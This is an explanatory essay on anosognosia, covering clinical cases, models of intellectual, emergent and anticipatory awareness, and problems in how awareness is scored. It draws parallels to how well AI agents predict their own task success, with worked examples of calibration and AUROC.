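# Anosognosia and whether AI systems can predict their own task success

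## What anosognosia is and how self-assessment is measured

Anosognosia is a lack of awareness of one's own impairment after brain damage or in dementia. Someone with anosognosia may say that a paralysed arm works, or forget every detail of a story and still say their memory is normal for their age. The neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word in 1914 from Greek roots meaning "without", "disease" and "knowledge". According to *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, he was describing two patients who had a paralysed left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain and "were unaware of or seemed to be unaware" of the paralysis.

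For several decades, clinicians have treated this unawareness as a set of problems that can occur separately. A patient may misjudge their abilities in general, wrongly predict how they will do on a particular task, or fail to notice errors while making them. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, can similarly estimate its chance of success before it starts, revise that estimate as it works, and grade its result at the end. An agent that is accurate at one of these points may or may not be accurate at the others.

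### Two patients

*Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022) describes a 53-year-old religion teacher from Sicily whose stroke paralyzed the right side of her body (hemiplegia). She scored 15 out of 100 on a standard index of independence in daily activities. When a doctor asked whether she had difficulty drinking from a glass with her right hand, she answered "not very much". She answered similarly about washing her hands, but admitted to trouble with clapping. She then rated, from 0 to 3, her difficulty with each of twelve everyday actions that need both hands or both legs, such as tying a knot or walking upstairs. Her eldest daughter and the physiotherapist rated her on the same actions. Her total differed from theirs by 18 points out of a possible 36, and a difference above 6.2 counts as a sign of anosognosia.

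Her case is unusual because her damage was in the left hemisphere, and clinicians mostly see anosognosia for hemiplegia after damage to the right. Her unawareness was partial, while other patients are much less aware of their paralysis. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* describes a man with right-hemisphere damage who could not understand why nobody was helping him get up to walk. When the doctor asked if he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right and shook it.

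The patient with memory loss was a 72-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia. Prigatano, Russell and Meites (2024), in *Studying lack of awareness of cognitive decline in neurodegenerative diseases*, report that he described no unusual trouble with his memory, knew that his wife disagreed, and seemed puzzled that anyone wanted to examine him. He scored 0 out of 39 on a delayed test of story recall. He rated himself 128 out of 150 on a questionnaire about everyday competence, while his wife rated him 98. During the examination he said that some of the memory tests were hard, but he attributed this to his age and still maintained that he had no memory problem.

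The man seems to have noticed a difficulty as it happened without changing what he said about himself.

Prigatano and colleagues compared him with a 69-year-old woman whose memory scores were about as bad (2 out of 39 on the same delayed test) and who also reported no memory problem. After the examination, she admitted that she had known all along but had been too anxious to say so. Her spouse rated her anxiety or anger when the subject came up at 8 out of 10, compared with 2 for the man. Prigatano and colleagues call her case denial, a way of coping with something one knows, and reserve the term anosognosia for his. Two cases cannot show how common either condition is, but they do show a weakness of every method that relies on asking people, since someone who reports no problem may be unaware of it or unwilling to admit it.

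### Where it occurs and how often

Anosognosia is best known in people with paralysis or memory loss, but *Functional Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Disease* also lists blindness from damage to the visual cortex, loss of part of the visual field, traumatic brain injury, multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease, and Huntington's disease, among other conditions.

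Estimates of how common anosognosia is vary too widely to summarise in a single figure. For paralysis after a stroke, Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, give a range of 15% to 54.1%, depending on the assessment method. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, gives 10–18% of patients in the acute phase. For Alzheimer's disease, Hallam, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, give a wider range of 20% to 80% and attribute part of the variation to the large number of screening instruments in use. Prigatano and colleagues cite an estimate that severe anosognosia alone affects 55.6% of people with Alzheimer's disease and 9.5% of those with mild cognitive impairment.

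Brain injury shows most clearly how the threshold drives the figure. Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026), in *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, put the share of patients with impaired self-awareness after moderate to severe injury at 30–50%, but at 76–97% in the early months if any degree of it counts. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020) reports 20% under a much stricter rule, which requires patients to rate themselves at least 20 points above their relatives' rating on the same 150-point questionnaire that the man of 72 filled in. His gap was 30 points, so he would pass. The woman's gap was 12. She would have counted under an older rule of 9 or 10 points and would not count now, although nothing about her would be different. (Researchers drew up both rules for brain injury, so applying them to these two is only an illustration.)

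Results also depend on how the questions are asked. Damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech, so studies that relied on interviews tended to miss or exclude patients with such damage. Beccherle and colleagues report that 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia when researchers used drawings of actions instead of spoken questions. The timing of the test matters too, because unawareness of paralysis usually weakens or disappears within weeks of the stroke, and until then it can come and go within minutes.

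### Three kinds of awareness and the dispute over their order

In *Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation*, Crosson, Barco and colleagues (1989) divided deficits of awareness after brain injury into three types: intellectual, emergent and anticipatory. They argued that the type determines which compensations a patient can use. Most later work starts from this division.

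Intellectual awareness, or more plainly standing self-knowledge, is knowing that one has a deficit and understanding some of its consequences. It covers what someone says about their abilities in general, outside any task. Emergent awareness is noticing one's errors or difficulties as they happen. Anticipatory awareness is predicting, before a task, how well one will do or where one will have difficulty. For example, suppose a woman with a failing memory needs to buy six things. She shows standing self-knowledge if she tells her doctor that she forgets things, emergent awareness if she realises in the shop that she can recall only four of the six, and anticipatory awareness if she expects, while still at home, to forget two of them.

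Crosson and colleagues arranged the three kinds of awareness as a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base, emergent awareness above it and anticipatory awareness at the top. Sigala and colleagues explain that in this model each level depends on the ones below. A patient can recognise a problem as it arises only if they know they have a deficit, and can foresee a problem only if they have both that knowledge and the ability to recognise problems as they arise.

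This is a strong claim. Three kinds of awareness, each either present or absent, give eight possible profiles, but the pyramid permits only four: none of the three, intellectual alone, intellectual with emergent, or all three. For example, it rules out patients who notice errors but have no general knowledge of a deficit, and patients who correctly predict failure but miss it as it happens. Both profiles seem possible. Someone could predict a poor score by remembering what the doctor said, without being able to track their own performance. The man of 72 looks at least a little like the other excluded profile, though a passing remark that a test is hard is weak evidence of emergent awareness. Studies that measured all three kinds of awareness in the same patients are a better test of the claim.

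Toglia and Kirk (2000) dropped the hierarchy because they thought it did not capture the complexity of what patients show. They proposed a dynamic relationship between a person's knowledge and beliefs, the demands of the task and the situation. They mainly distinguish the knowledge a person has before a task from the awareness that the task activates. The knowledge is relatively stable, but the awareness can change with how familiar or complex the task is and how much feedback it provides, so one patient may show good awareness while making tea and very little while handling money.

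Both models allow for a patient who can recite their deficits but does not notice them in action, which clinicians see often. Hulbig describes this as a common pattern after traumatic brain injury, with intellectual awareness fairly well preserved and the other two kinds badly impaired. The models differ on the reverse case. In Crosson and colleagues' model, monitoring during a task requires the stored knowledge. Toglia and Kirk's model does not require it, so a patient whose general statements about themselves are wrong could still have awareness during a task. Half of the 54 studies on their model gathered in *Revisiting the dynamic comprehensive model of self-awareness* (2022) examined how general self-awareness relates to awareness during tasks.

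### Why four measurements and not three

Toglia and Kirk call awareness that a task activates "online" awareness, but later authors disagree about what the term covers. Sigala and colleagues include both recognising errors as they occur and appraising the demands of the task at hand. They equate this appraisal with Crosson's anticipatory awareness, so on their reading online awareness includes prediction. Cho's summary of the model also includes self-evaluation. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* uses the term only for noticing mistakes while doing something. An observer watches the patient work through a long attention test or a household task with many steps, counts the errors and records which ones the patient notices or tries to correct. The review treats asking patients to estimate their test score as a separate method. A finding that "online awareness"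 is impaired could therefore refer to prediction, noticing errors or both, and readers have to look up what the researchers did. It is safer to state when awareness was measured than to use the term "online".

The term "anticipatory" has a similar but smaller problem. Beccherle and colleagues describe a recent test battery for hemiplegia that classifies questions about the patient's future recovery as anticipatory awareness. A patient could be quite wrong about their recovery over the coming months and still correctly predict that they will drop the cup in front of them.

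A bigger ambiguity is what it means to report a deficit "afterwards". It can mean making a general statement about one's abilities after some attempts, or judging the attempt just made. A widely used bedside interview contains both. Examiners first ask "Can you move your left arm?" and later say, "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?" In the scoring that *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* sets out, a patient who denies the paralysis but admits to not having reached the hand gets 1 point, and a patient who denies the paralysis and does not reach the hand gets 2. Both count as anosognosic, even though the first judged the attempt correctly and the second may sincerely believe that the arm moved.

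Hallam and colleagues treat all studies in which patients score themselves on a cognitive test as using a single method, whether the patients do so before or after taking it. *Measuring Adolescent Self-Awareness and Accuracy Using a Performance-Based Assessment and Parental Report* distinguishes more carefully between kinds of self-assessment. It compares a judgement made straight after a task with the actual performance, and treats the result as a measure of awareness of performance, separate from what the person knows about themselves in general.

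That leaves four measurements. Here they are as one might put them to a patient and to an AI agent that repairs software.

| Measurement | When | With a patient | With an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing self-knowledge | Outside any task | "Can you move your left arm?" | "What share of bugs like these can you fix?" |
| Anticipatory awareness | Before a particular task | "How many of these fifteen words will you recall?" | The chance it gives of fixing this bug, before its first step |
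| Emergent awareness | During the task | The share of errors the patient notices or corrects | Whether it notices that its last change made things worse |
| Post-task judgement | Straight after the task | "Have you done it?" | The chance it gives that the finished repair works |

All but the third method rely on the patient's or system's answers to questions. Other methods are needed to detect what clinicians call implicit awareness, in which a person denies a deficit but behaves in a way that fits it.

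### Scoring an estimate

Most clinical scores of awareness measure a gap, such as the 30 points between the memory patient's rating and his wife's. The gap shows whether someone overestimates their abilities overall, but not whether they know which things they are bad at. Memory researchers test this by having a patient study a list of word pairs and predict, for each pair, whether they will recall it. Hallam and colleagues distinguish two scores that can be calculated from these predictions, the overall level of over- or underconfidence and the "resolution", meaning how closely the predictions rise and fall with actual performance. A patient who expects to remember far too many pairs, but forgets the few they had doubts about, does badly on overall confidence and fairly well on resolution.

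Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Hallam and colleagues use "calibration" for the overall level of the estimates. Hulbig pairs the same word with "sensitivity", which most researchers would recognise as discrimination, or how well the estimates rank successes above failures, whatever their average level. In work on AI and on forecasting, calibration usually means the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a well-calibrated system should succeed at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. "Calibration" has that meaning from here on.

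Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and solves three, so its base rate, the share of tasks it solves, is 0.3. Before each task, it outputs a probability of success. It could output 0.3 every time. It could output 0.9 for the three tasks it goes on to solve and 0.7 for the seven it fails. Or it could output 0.9 every time.

Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate. It is zero for the constant estimate of 0.3. The mixed estimates have a mean of (3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.76, so their overconfidence is 0.76 − 0.3 = 0.46.

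AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the fraction of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success received the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs here. A constant estimate ties on all 21 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The mixed estimates rank all 21 correctly and score a perfect 1.

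The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Always saying 0.3 gives a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the three successes and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the seven failures, so the score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. The mixed estimates have a squared error of only 0.01 on each success but 0.49 on each failure, so their score is 0.346.

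Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the estimates into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the tasks. The constant estimate of 0.3 puts every task in one bin with no gap, so its ECE is 0. The mixed estimates fall into two bins. The three tasks at 0.9 all succeeded (a gap of 0.1) and the seven at 0.7 all failed (a gap of 0.7), so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52. This is slightly more than the overconfidence of 0.46 because ECE adds the small underconfidence on the successes, while the plain average subtracts it.

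| Stated probabilities | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.9 on the successes, 0.7 on the failures | 0.46 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.52 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The first system helps a user predict how many of the ten tasks will get done, but not choose which ones to hand over. The second helps with the choice but not the prediction. If each success earns one point and each failure loses one, a task is worth handing over when its chance of success exceeds 0.5. A user who trusts the first system's estimates hands over nothing and scores 0. One who trusts the second system's estimates hands over all ten tasks and scores −4. But a user who has learned from experience that the second system's 0.9 tends to mean success and its 0.7 failure hands over three tasks and scores 3, the best possible result.

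If a system discriminates well but is poorly calibrated, an outsider with a record of past outcomes on similar tasks can correct its estimates. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0 lowers the Brier score from 0.346 to zero. Relabelling can't improve the constant 0.3, because it carries no information about individual tasks. The third system is the most worrying, because it is even more overconfident than the second, and a user who corrects for this gets only the base rate.

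The Brier score alone would mislead here because it ranks the uninformative 0.3 above the mixed estimates. It combines calibration and discrimination, and it depends on how hard the tasks are. A system that always predicts its own base rate b scores b × (1 − b), which is 0.21 at a base rate of 0.3, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. A Brier score of 0.15 is therefore better than that strategy's score at a base rate of 0.3 but worse at 0.9. Overconfidence also varies with difficulty. A system that estimates 0.76 for every task is overconfident by 0.46 when it solves 30% of the tasks and underconfident by 0.14 when it solves 90%.

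A system can also have zero overconfidence and still rank its tasks in the wrong order. If it gave its three successes a probability of 0 and its seven failures about 0.43, its average prediction would be 0.3, which matches its success rate. But its AUROC would be 0, because it gave every failure a higher probability than every success.

These scores best suit predictions and post-task judgements, because both give one probability per task. The natural score for emergent awareness is the share of errors noticed, ideally reported with the number of false alarms. A single general statement about one's abilities gives only the gap between claimed and actual success rates, unless the question covers several kinds of task and the answers can be ranked.

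AUROC can't be calculated without at least one success and one failure. Someone with a completely paralysed arm fails every two-handed task, which leaves no pairs to compare. One clinical test avoids this problem by having patients compare tasks. They see two drawings, one of a one-handed task, such as combing their hair, and one of a two-handed task, such as folding a sheet of paper, and say which would be easier for them now. Like AUROC, the test involves ranking. Of the 73 brain-damaged patients who took it, 31% gave distorted answers, although as a group the patients judged the complexity of the actions as well as healthy people did. Beccherle and colleagues add that some patients' results disagreed with those from the questionnaire the Sicilian teacher filled in, on which patients rate how well they can do each action.

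## Patient studies that measure all three kinds of awareness

A group at Trinity College Dublin has run two studies that measured all three kinds of awareness in each participant, one in people with head injuries and the other in people with degenerative brain diseases. These measurements can be used to test Crosson and colleagues' pyramid. The results of the two studies suggest different ways of dividing up awareness.

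### Thirty-one people with head injuries

O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2006), in *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, tested 31 people with a traumatic brain injury and 31 healthy controls. They measured standing self-knowledge with an interview and three questionnaires covering everyday competence, behaviour linked to the frontal lobes, and everyday slips such as forgetting why you went into a room. The questionnaire score was the gap between a person's answers and those of someone who knew them well.

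For emergent awareness, participants did a task that tests sustained attention. Digits appeared one after another, and participants had to respond to every digit except 3. If they responded to a 3 by mistake, they had to say "hit". Each person's score was the share of these errors they reported.

For anticipatory awareness, participants predicted their results on two tests before taking them. The tests were digit span, in which people repeat back strings of digits, and word fluency, in which they come up with as many words as they can that begin with a given letter.

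Prediction and error detection correlated at 0.717, so people who predicted their scores well also tended to notice their errors. Standing self-knowledge correlated with neither (0.184 and 0.009).

This fits poorly with the pyramid, in which standing self-knowledge supports the other two kinds of awareness. If standing self-knowledge is a prerequisite for detecting errors, nobody with poor self-knowledge can be good at detecting them, so that corner of a scatter plot should be empty. The pyramid could still be right despite a correlation of zero if nearly all the participants knew enough about their deficits to meet the prerequisite. But some of them had quite low awareness, so I would not expect that corner to be empty.

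The obvious interpretation is that there are two kinds of awareness rather than three: what people believe about themselves in general, and how well they track a particular task before or during it. This is close to Toglia and Kirk's division. *Levels of self-awareness after acute brain injury* (Abreu et al., 2001) had already compared patients' perceptions with rehabilitation specialists' and found no hierarchy among the levels of self-awareness.

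With only 31 people, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around 0.184 runs from about −0.18 to 0.51, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link between standing self-knowledge and the other two kinds of awareness. The evidence that the correlations differ is stronger. If the true correlations were equal, a gap as wide as the one between 0.717 and 0.184 would occur in a sample this size only about 1% of the time.

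The correlation of 0.717 between prediction and error detection could reflect nearly one ability or two related ones. The two scores share about half their variation (0.717² ≈ 0.51), so people could still be good at one and bad at the other. But no test is perfectly repeatable, and this lowers the observed correlation. If each score had a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.72.

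### Problems with the scores

The Dublin group's prediction score is the difference between prediction and performance, divided by the prediction and multiplied by 100. Here are the scores for some possible digit spans.

| Predicted | Recalled | Error in digits | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 4 too many | 50% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 too few | −100% |
| 8 | 6 | 2 too many | 25% |

The score gives under-predictions more weight than over-predictions. Over-predictions can never score above 100%, but under-predictions have no limit. Someone who expects to produce 2 words and produces 12 scores −500%. Suppose half a group predict that they will recall 8 digits and recall 4, while the other half predict 4 and recall 8. The first half score 50% and the second half score −100%, so the group averages −25% and appears underconfident, even though its average prediction equals its average performance.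 Dividing each difference by the sum of prediction and performance would give the two halves scores of 33% and −33%, which average to zero.

Keeping the sign also lets positive and negative errors cancel out when averaged. A patient with errors of 50% on one test and −50% on another averages zero, the same as someone who predicted both results exactly. The average therefore measures overconfidence but not discrimination.

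It can also favor pessimists. If a lower score always counts as better awareness, a healthy person who badly underestimates their memory scores as more aware than one who judges it correctly. The questionnaires have the same flaw. In the Dublin group's scoring, people have "increased knowledge" of their deficits if they rate themselves worse than their relatives rate them, even when the relatives are right.

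The "hit" score ignores false alarms, so someone who said "hit" after every response would score 100% without noticing any errors. A patient who does notice errors can still score low, because remembering to say "hit" is a second task. The score is also coarse when people make few errors. With three errors, the only possible scores are 0, 33, 67 and 100%.

A larger worry is that poor performance can make both of these scores worse. Suppose two patients each predict a digit span of 8, perhaps because that was about right before the injury. One recalls 6 digits and scores 25%, while the other recalls 4 and scores 50%. The second looks less aware only because his memory is worse. On the attention task, a lapse can both cause an error and prevent the person from noticing it. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that sustained attention was related to both prediction and error detection.

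Weak attention could explain the whole correlation of 0.717 only if it correlated at about 0.85 with each score, since 0.85 × 0.85 is roughly 0.72. In the group's study of degenerative diseases, error counts correlated with the two awareness scores at only about 0.44, which would account for a correlation of about 0.19. Error counts are a noisy measure of attention, so its true contribution is probably larger, but attention seems unlikely to explain the whole correlation.

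The study's comparison of high- and low-awareness patients deserves less weight. The two groups had similarly severe injuries, had been injured about as long ago, and did about equally well on standard tests, but the low-awareness group showed more disinhibition, more interpersonal problems and less everyday competence. The researchers formed the groups from a composite of the same awareness measures, so a difference in awareness was guaranteed. The composite also fits poorly with the study's main result, because if standing self-knowledge is unrelated to the other two kinds of awareness, "low awareness" combines people who misjudge themselves in general with people who miss their errors.

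Even the behavioural differences may partly result from how awareness was measured, because the questionnaires used to score awareness also ask about behaviour and competence. When a relative reports severe problems, the patient looks both more impaired and less aware.

### Two kinds of awareness or two kinds of test

The head-injury study measured standing self-knowledge with an interview and questionnaires about daily life, but measured prediction and error detection with laboratory tests of attention, memory and word-finding. Scores from similar tests tend to correlate for that reason alone. The subject matter also differed, and a man who misjudges how he treats his family may still know how many digits he can remember. In a fairer test, the patient would rate his general ability to remember digits, predict how he will do on a digit test, and then take it to see whether he notices his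 mistakes.

Fischer, Trexler and Gauggel (2004), in *Awareness of activity limitations and prediction of performance*, measured some but not all of the three kinds of awareness. They studied 24 patients with brain injuries and 22 with orthopaedic disorders, who had physical limitations but no brain injury. Patients predicted how well they would learn a list of words and how fast they would tap a finger. They also filled in a questionnaire about their everyday competence, and the researchers compared their answers with staff ratings.

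As a group, the brain-injured patients were overconfident about the word list but not about finger tapping. Similarly, on the questionnaire, patients with traumatic brain injuries overrated themselves overall and on social and emotional matters, but agreed with staff about physical abilities and basic self-care. The task-based measure and the questionnaire agreed poorly. The researchers thought this might be because they capture different aspects or levels of self-awareness. They may be right, but two brief tasks and a broad questionnaire would probably agree poorly even if they measured the same thing. The researchers did not measure error detection.

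*Metacognitive and online error awareness deficits after prefrontal cortex lesions* (Hoerold, Pender and Robertson, 2013) compared patients with damage to the left or right prefrontal cortex with patients whose damage was further back in the brain. The frontal patients had poorer general self-knowledge and were worse at noticing errors as they made them, but the two deficits did not correlate significantly.

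These results are compatible, because frontal damage can lower both scores on average even if the patients with the worst standing self-knowledge are not the ones who miss the most errors. Hoerold and colleagues suggest that standing self-knowledge depends on both frontal lobes, while moment-to-moment error processing depends more on the right one. This fits the separation in the head-injury study, but their study has the same confound, because it measured different kinds of awareness with different kinds of test, and a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that two things are unrelated.

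In *The Self-Awareness Multilevel Assessment Scale*, Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues (2020) tried out a scale on 25 patients with severe brain injuries. For each patient, the same therapist rated all three kinds of awareness after watching the patient for up to ten sessions and talking to physiotherapists and relatives. The scale has two items on standing self-knowledge, one on emergent awareness and five on anticipatory awareness. Patients score best on an item if they recognise a difficulty unprompted, less well if they need a cue, and worst if they miss it even with one.

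Bivona and colleagues had no established measure to check the emergent and anticipatory parts of the scale against, so they used the judgement of a neuropsychologist with about 30 years' experience. She rated all three kinds of awareness without seeing the therapists' scores. The scale's total score accounted for 50% of the variation in her ratings of standing self-knowledge, 54% for emergent awareness and 46% for anticipatory awareness.

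One total predicted all three ratings about equally well, which would be unlikely if the ratings were largely unrelated. The three kinds of awareness may go together in severely injured patients, or a clinician who thinks a patient is unaware may give them low ratings on all three. The second possibility is the opposite of the problem in the head-injury study, where using different methods may have made the measurements seem less closely related.

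The results showed a slight trace of the two-way division. The gap between patients' and relatives' questionnaire answers significantly improved the prediction of the neuropsychologist's ratings for standing self-knowledge, but fell just short of significance for the other two kinds of awareness (p = 0.08 and 0.09). With only 25 patients, the study was too small to support a firm conclusion from this difference.

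Bivona and colleagues also define anticipatory awareness more strictly. They argue that merely describing expected difficulties is still a form of declared knowledge. Their scale therefore measures whether patients set realistic goals, use strategies to avoid trouble and carry those strategies over to new situations, none of which is needed to predict a digit span perfectly.

Combining several measurements into one score can hide differences even within a single kind of awareness. In *Metacognitive Monitoring in Moderate and Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, Chiou, Carlson and colleagues (2011) compared confidence judgements made during cognitive tests with actual performance. The patients were less accurate than healthy people on some indices but not on others, so a patient group can look impaired or unimpaired depending on the index chosen.

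### When prediction and error detection come apart

The strongest evidence against treating prediction and error detection as a single kind of awareness comes from the Dublin group's other study. In *Loss of insight in frontotemporal dementia, corticobasal degeneration and progressive supranuclear palsy*, O'Keeffe, Murray and colleagues tested 35 patients and 20 healthy caregivers. Fourteen patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often changes behaviour and personality early on. Eleven had corticobasal degeneration and ten had progressive supranuclear palsy. Both of these diseases are best known for impairing movement, but they can also disturb frontal functions.

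The methods were much the same as before, but the researchers slowed the digit task down for the patients and added a second task. In the new task, the letters X and Y alternate, and participants must respond to each letter unless it repeats the previous one. It had 590 letters that required a response and 40 repeats. Participants also predicted their scores on spatial span, a memory test for patterns, as well as on digit span and word fluency.

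All three patient groups had poorer awareness than the caregivers. The patients overestimated how well they would do on the tests, while the caregivers tended to underestimate. The patient groups did not differ in standing self-knowledge, but those with frontotemporal dementia were worse at noticing errors than the other two groups. Compared with the other participants, they were also worse at noticing errors than at predicting their results. The analysis accounted for the total number of errors, so the result does not simply reflect these patients making more of them.

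Plutino, Camerucci and colleagues found something similar in *Insight in frontotemporal dementia and progressive supranuclear palsy*, without asking patients to say "hit". Patients with frontotemporal dementia corrected themselves less often than those with progressive supranuclear palsy, although both groups made a similar number of errors. The number of self-corrections distinguished the two diseases with an AUROC of 0.79. This makes it less likely that the Dublin patients had just forgotten the instruction, although a patient may notice an error and not bother to correct it.

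The Dublin patients' other test results also divide awareness differently from the head-injury study. Prediction seems to have more in common with standing self-knowledge than with error detection. Patients who were poor at recognising emotions in faces tended to have poor standing self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.591) and to predict badly (0.789). Error detection was unrelated to any of the emotional measures, and its only predictor in the final statistical analysis was the number of errors on the digit task.

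The clearest difference between the diseases lies within online awareness, between noticing errors and predicting performance. A model that divides awareness only into standing self-knowledge and online awareness does not explain this difference, though O'Keeffe and colleagues conclude that their findings fit that division. The findings do fit the broader idea that awareness has parts.

The evidence is thin, however, because the comparisons within the frontotemporal group include just seven or eight of the fourteen patients. The scores are also standardised, so a better prediction score means only that these patients were less far behind everyone else, not that they predicted well.

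Another possible explanation is that catching an error in a stream of digits is simply more demanding than guessing a test score beforehand. If so, damage to a single ability that both tasks share would show up first in error detection. To rule this out, researchers would need to complete a double dissociation by finding patients who notice their errors about as well as healthy people do but predict their performance badly.

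None of these studies found such patients. People with corticobasal degeneration or progressive supranuclear palsy came closest. They overestimated their scores but noticed errors better than people with frontotemporal dementia, though their awareness was still worse than the caregivers'.

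## Patient experiments on what a failed attempt teaches

The studies above measured each kind of awareness once, so they can't show whether a failure changes what a patient predicts next. The 72-year-old memory patient found some of his tests hard and still maintained that he had no memory problem. A failure may not change a patient's general belief because they don't notice it, because they notice it but don't treat it as evidence about what they can do, or because they accept it and then forget it. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask the same person the same question before an attempt, straight afterwards and again later. Researchers who give AI systems feedback on their failures need much the same design.

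### The Cognitive Awareness Model

The Cognitive Awareness Model is the best-known account of how failures should change self-knowledge. Agnew and Morris proposed it in 1998 to explain anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease, and Morris and Mograbi reformulated it in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease* (2013).

The model starts from a "personal data base", a store of general knowledge about oneself, such as "I'm good with names". Suppose a woman whose store holds this belief meets a neighbour and can't recall his name. *Response* (Bertrand, Fischer and Mograbi, 2020) describes "comparator mechanisms" that check her performance against the store's record of her ability. When they detect the mismatch, they pass the result to a metacognitive awareness system, and she becomes conscious that she has failed. The store should also change, so that after enough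 failures it holds "I forget names".

The model allows for three types of anosognosia, depending on where this process breaks down. In mnemonic anosognosia, the woman notices that she has failed, but the information is not retained in the store. In executive anosognosia, the comparators do not detect the mismatch. Researchers define the third type, primary anosognosia, less consistently. In *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, Andrade, Guieysse and colleagues (2023) place the fault in the metacognitive awareness system. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, describe a breakdown in the connections that bring information together. On either definition, the comparators could detect an error without the patient becoming conscious of it.

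The type of anosognosia should affect how a patient's estimates of their own score change over time. Someone with mnemonic anosognosia should predict too high a score before the test, give a realistic estimate straight after it, and give higher estimates again later. Someone with executive or primary anosognosia should overestimate all three times, so spoken estimates can't separate these two types, although behaviour that fits the denied deficit might.

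Lenzoni and colleagues argue that the mnemonic type is the main one in Alzheimer's disease. In 2009, Mograbi, Brown and Morris called its result the "petrified self", a self-image that is stable but out of date. Alzheimer's disease makes it hard to form new memories, so recent failures don't update the self-image. Older memories last better, especially general facts about one's own life. A retired shopkeeper may still know that he was quick with figures but not remember getting last week's bills wrong.

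The metaphor overstates how fixed the self-image is. Lenzoni and colleagues themselves cite research in which people with mild dementia could still tell their life story and worried more than healthy people did about whether they were still the same person.

An out-of-date store of knowledge should cause errors only where something has changed. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi, 2016) describes an experiment that fits this. Patients and their spouses predicted their own and each other's scores on a memory test and a word-fluency test. The patients overestimated themselves but judged their spouses accurately. The spouses' abilities had not declined much, so old knowledge about them was still accurate. Both patients and spouses overestimated a fictional patient with moderate impairment, so the patients' accuracy did not extend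 to everyone else.

### Before, straight after and an hour later

Stewart, McGeown and colleagues (2010) tested the mnemonic account most directly, in *Anosognosia for memory impairment in Alzheimer's disease*. They studied 23 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 30 healthy older adults. Participants took a verbal paired associates test, in which they learned pairs of words and later had to recall the second word when given the first. They estimated their performance before the test, immediately after it and again after an hour.

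Before the test, the patients tended to overestimate their performance. Their estimates became more accurate immediately afterward, but an hour later they were no more accurate than before the test. Mnemonic anosognosia predicts this pattern. The pattern also counts against a purely executive explanation, because patients whose comparators missed every failure should not have made more accurate estimates after the test.

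It is less clear what happened during the hour. Patients may have forgotten taking the test, remembered the test but not how badly it went, or remembered the poor result and put it down to a bad day. Asking them after an hour what score they thought they had got, and separately what score they expected next time, would help to distinguish forgetting the result from explaining it away.

Another of Stewart and colleagues' results supports the forgetting explanation. The gap between patients' ratings of their own abilities and their carers' ratings was larger in patients who did worse on memory tests, but scores on other cognitive tests did not predict it. For ratings of memory, this could be the same problem that affects the Dublin group's prediction scores, where a worse memory is enough to make a patient look less aware. But patients with worse memory scores also had larger gaps in other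 areas, which that problem doesn't explain. Forgetting would explain them if a failing memory leaves every kind of self-knowledge out of date.

A training study gives weaker support than its title implies. *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer* (Silva, Pinho and colleagues, 2017) compared patients' predictions before and after a memory-training programme. According to Lenzoni and colleagues, both memory and the accuracy of judgements about it improved, but patients still overestimated their memory. Their judgements could have become more accurate without the patients learning anything about themselves, because better recall brings a patient's score closer to an unchanged prediction.

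Telling patients the result of each item doesn't seem to help much either. *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease* (Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) reviews an experiment by Cosentino and colleagues with 49 patients, 22 who were aware of their memory problems and 27 who were not. Before choosing each answer, patients rated how likely they were to recognise it. The unaware patients gave higher ratings than the aware ones to items they then got wrong, but similar ratings to items they got right. In one condition, the examiner told patients after every item whether they had been correct, but this made no overall difference to the ratings across the two groups. A failure to learn from item-by-item feedback therefore can't be what distinguishes the unaware patients from the aware ones.

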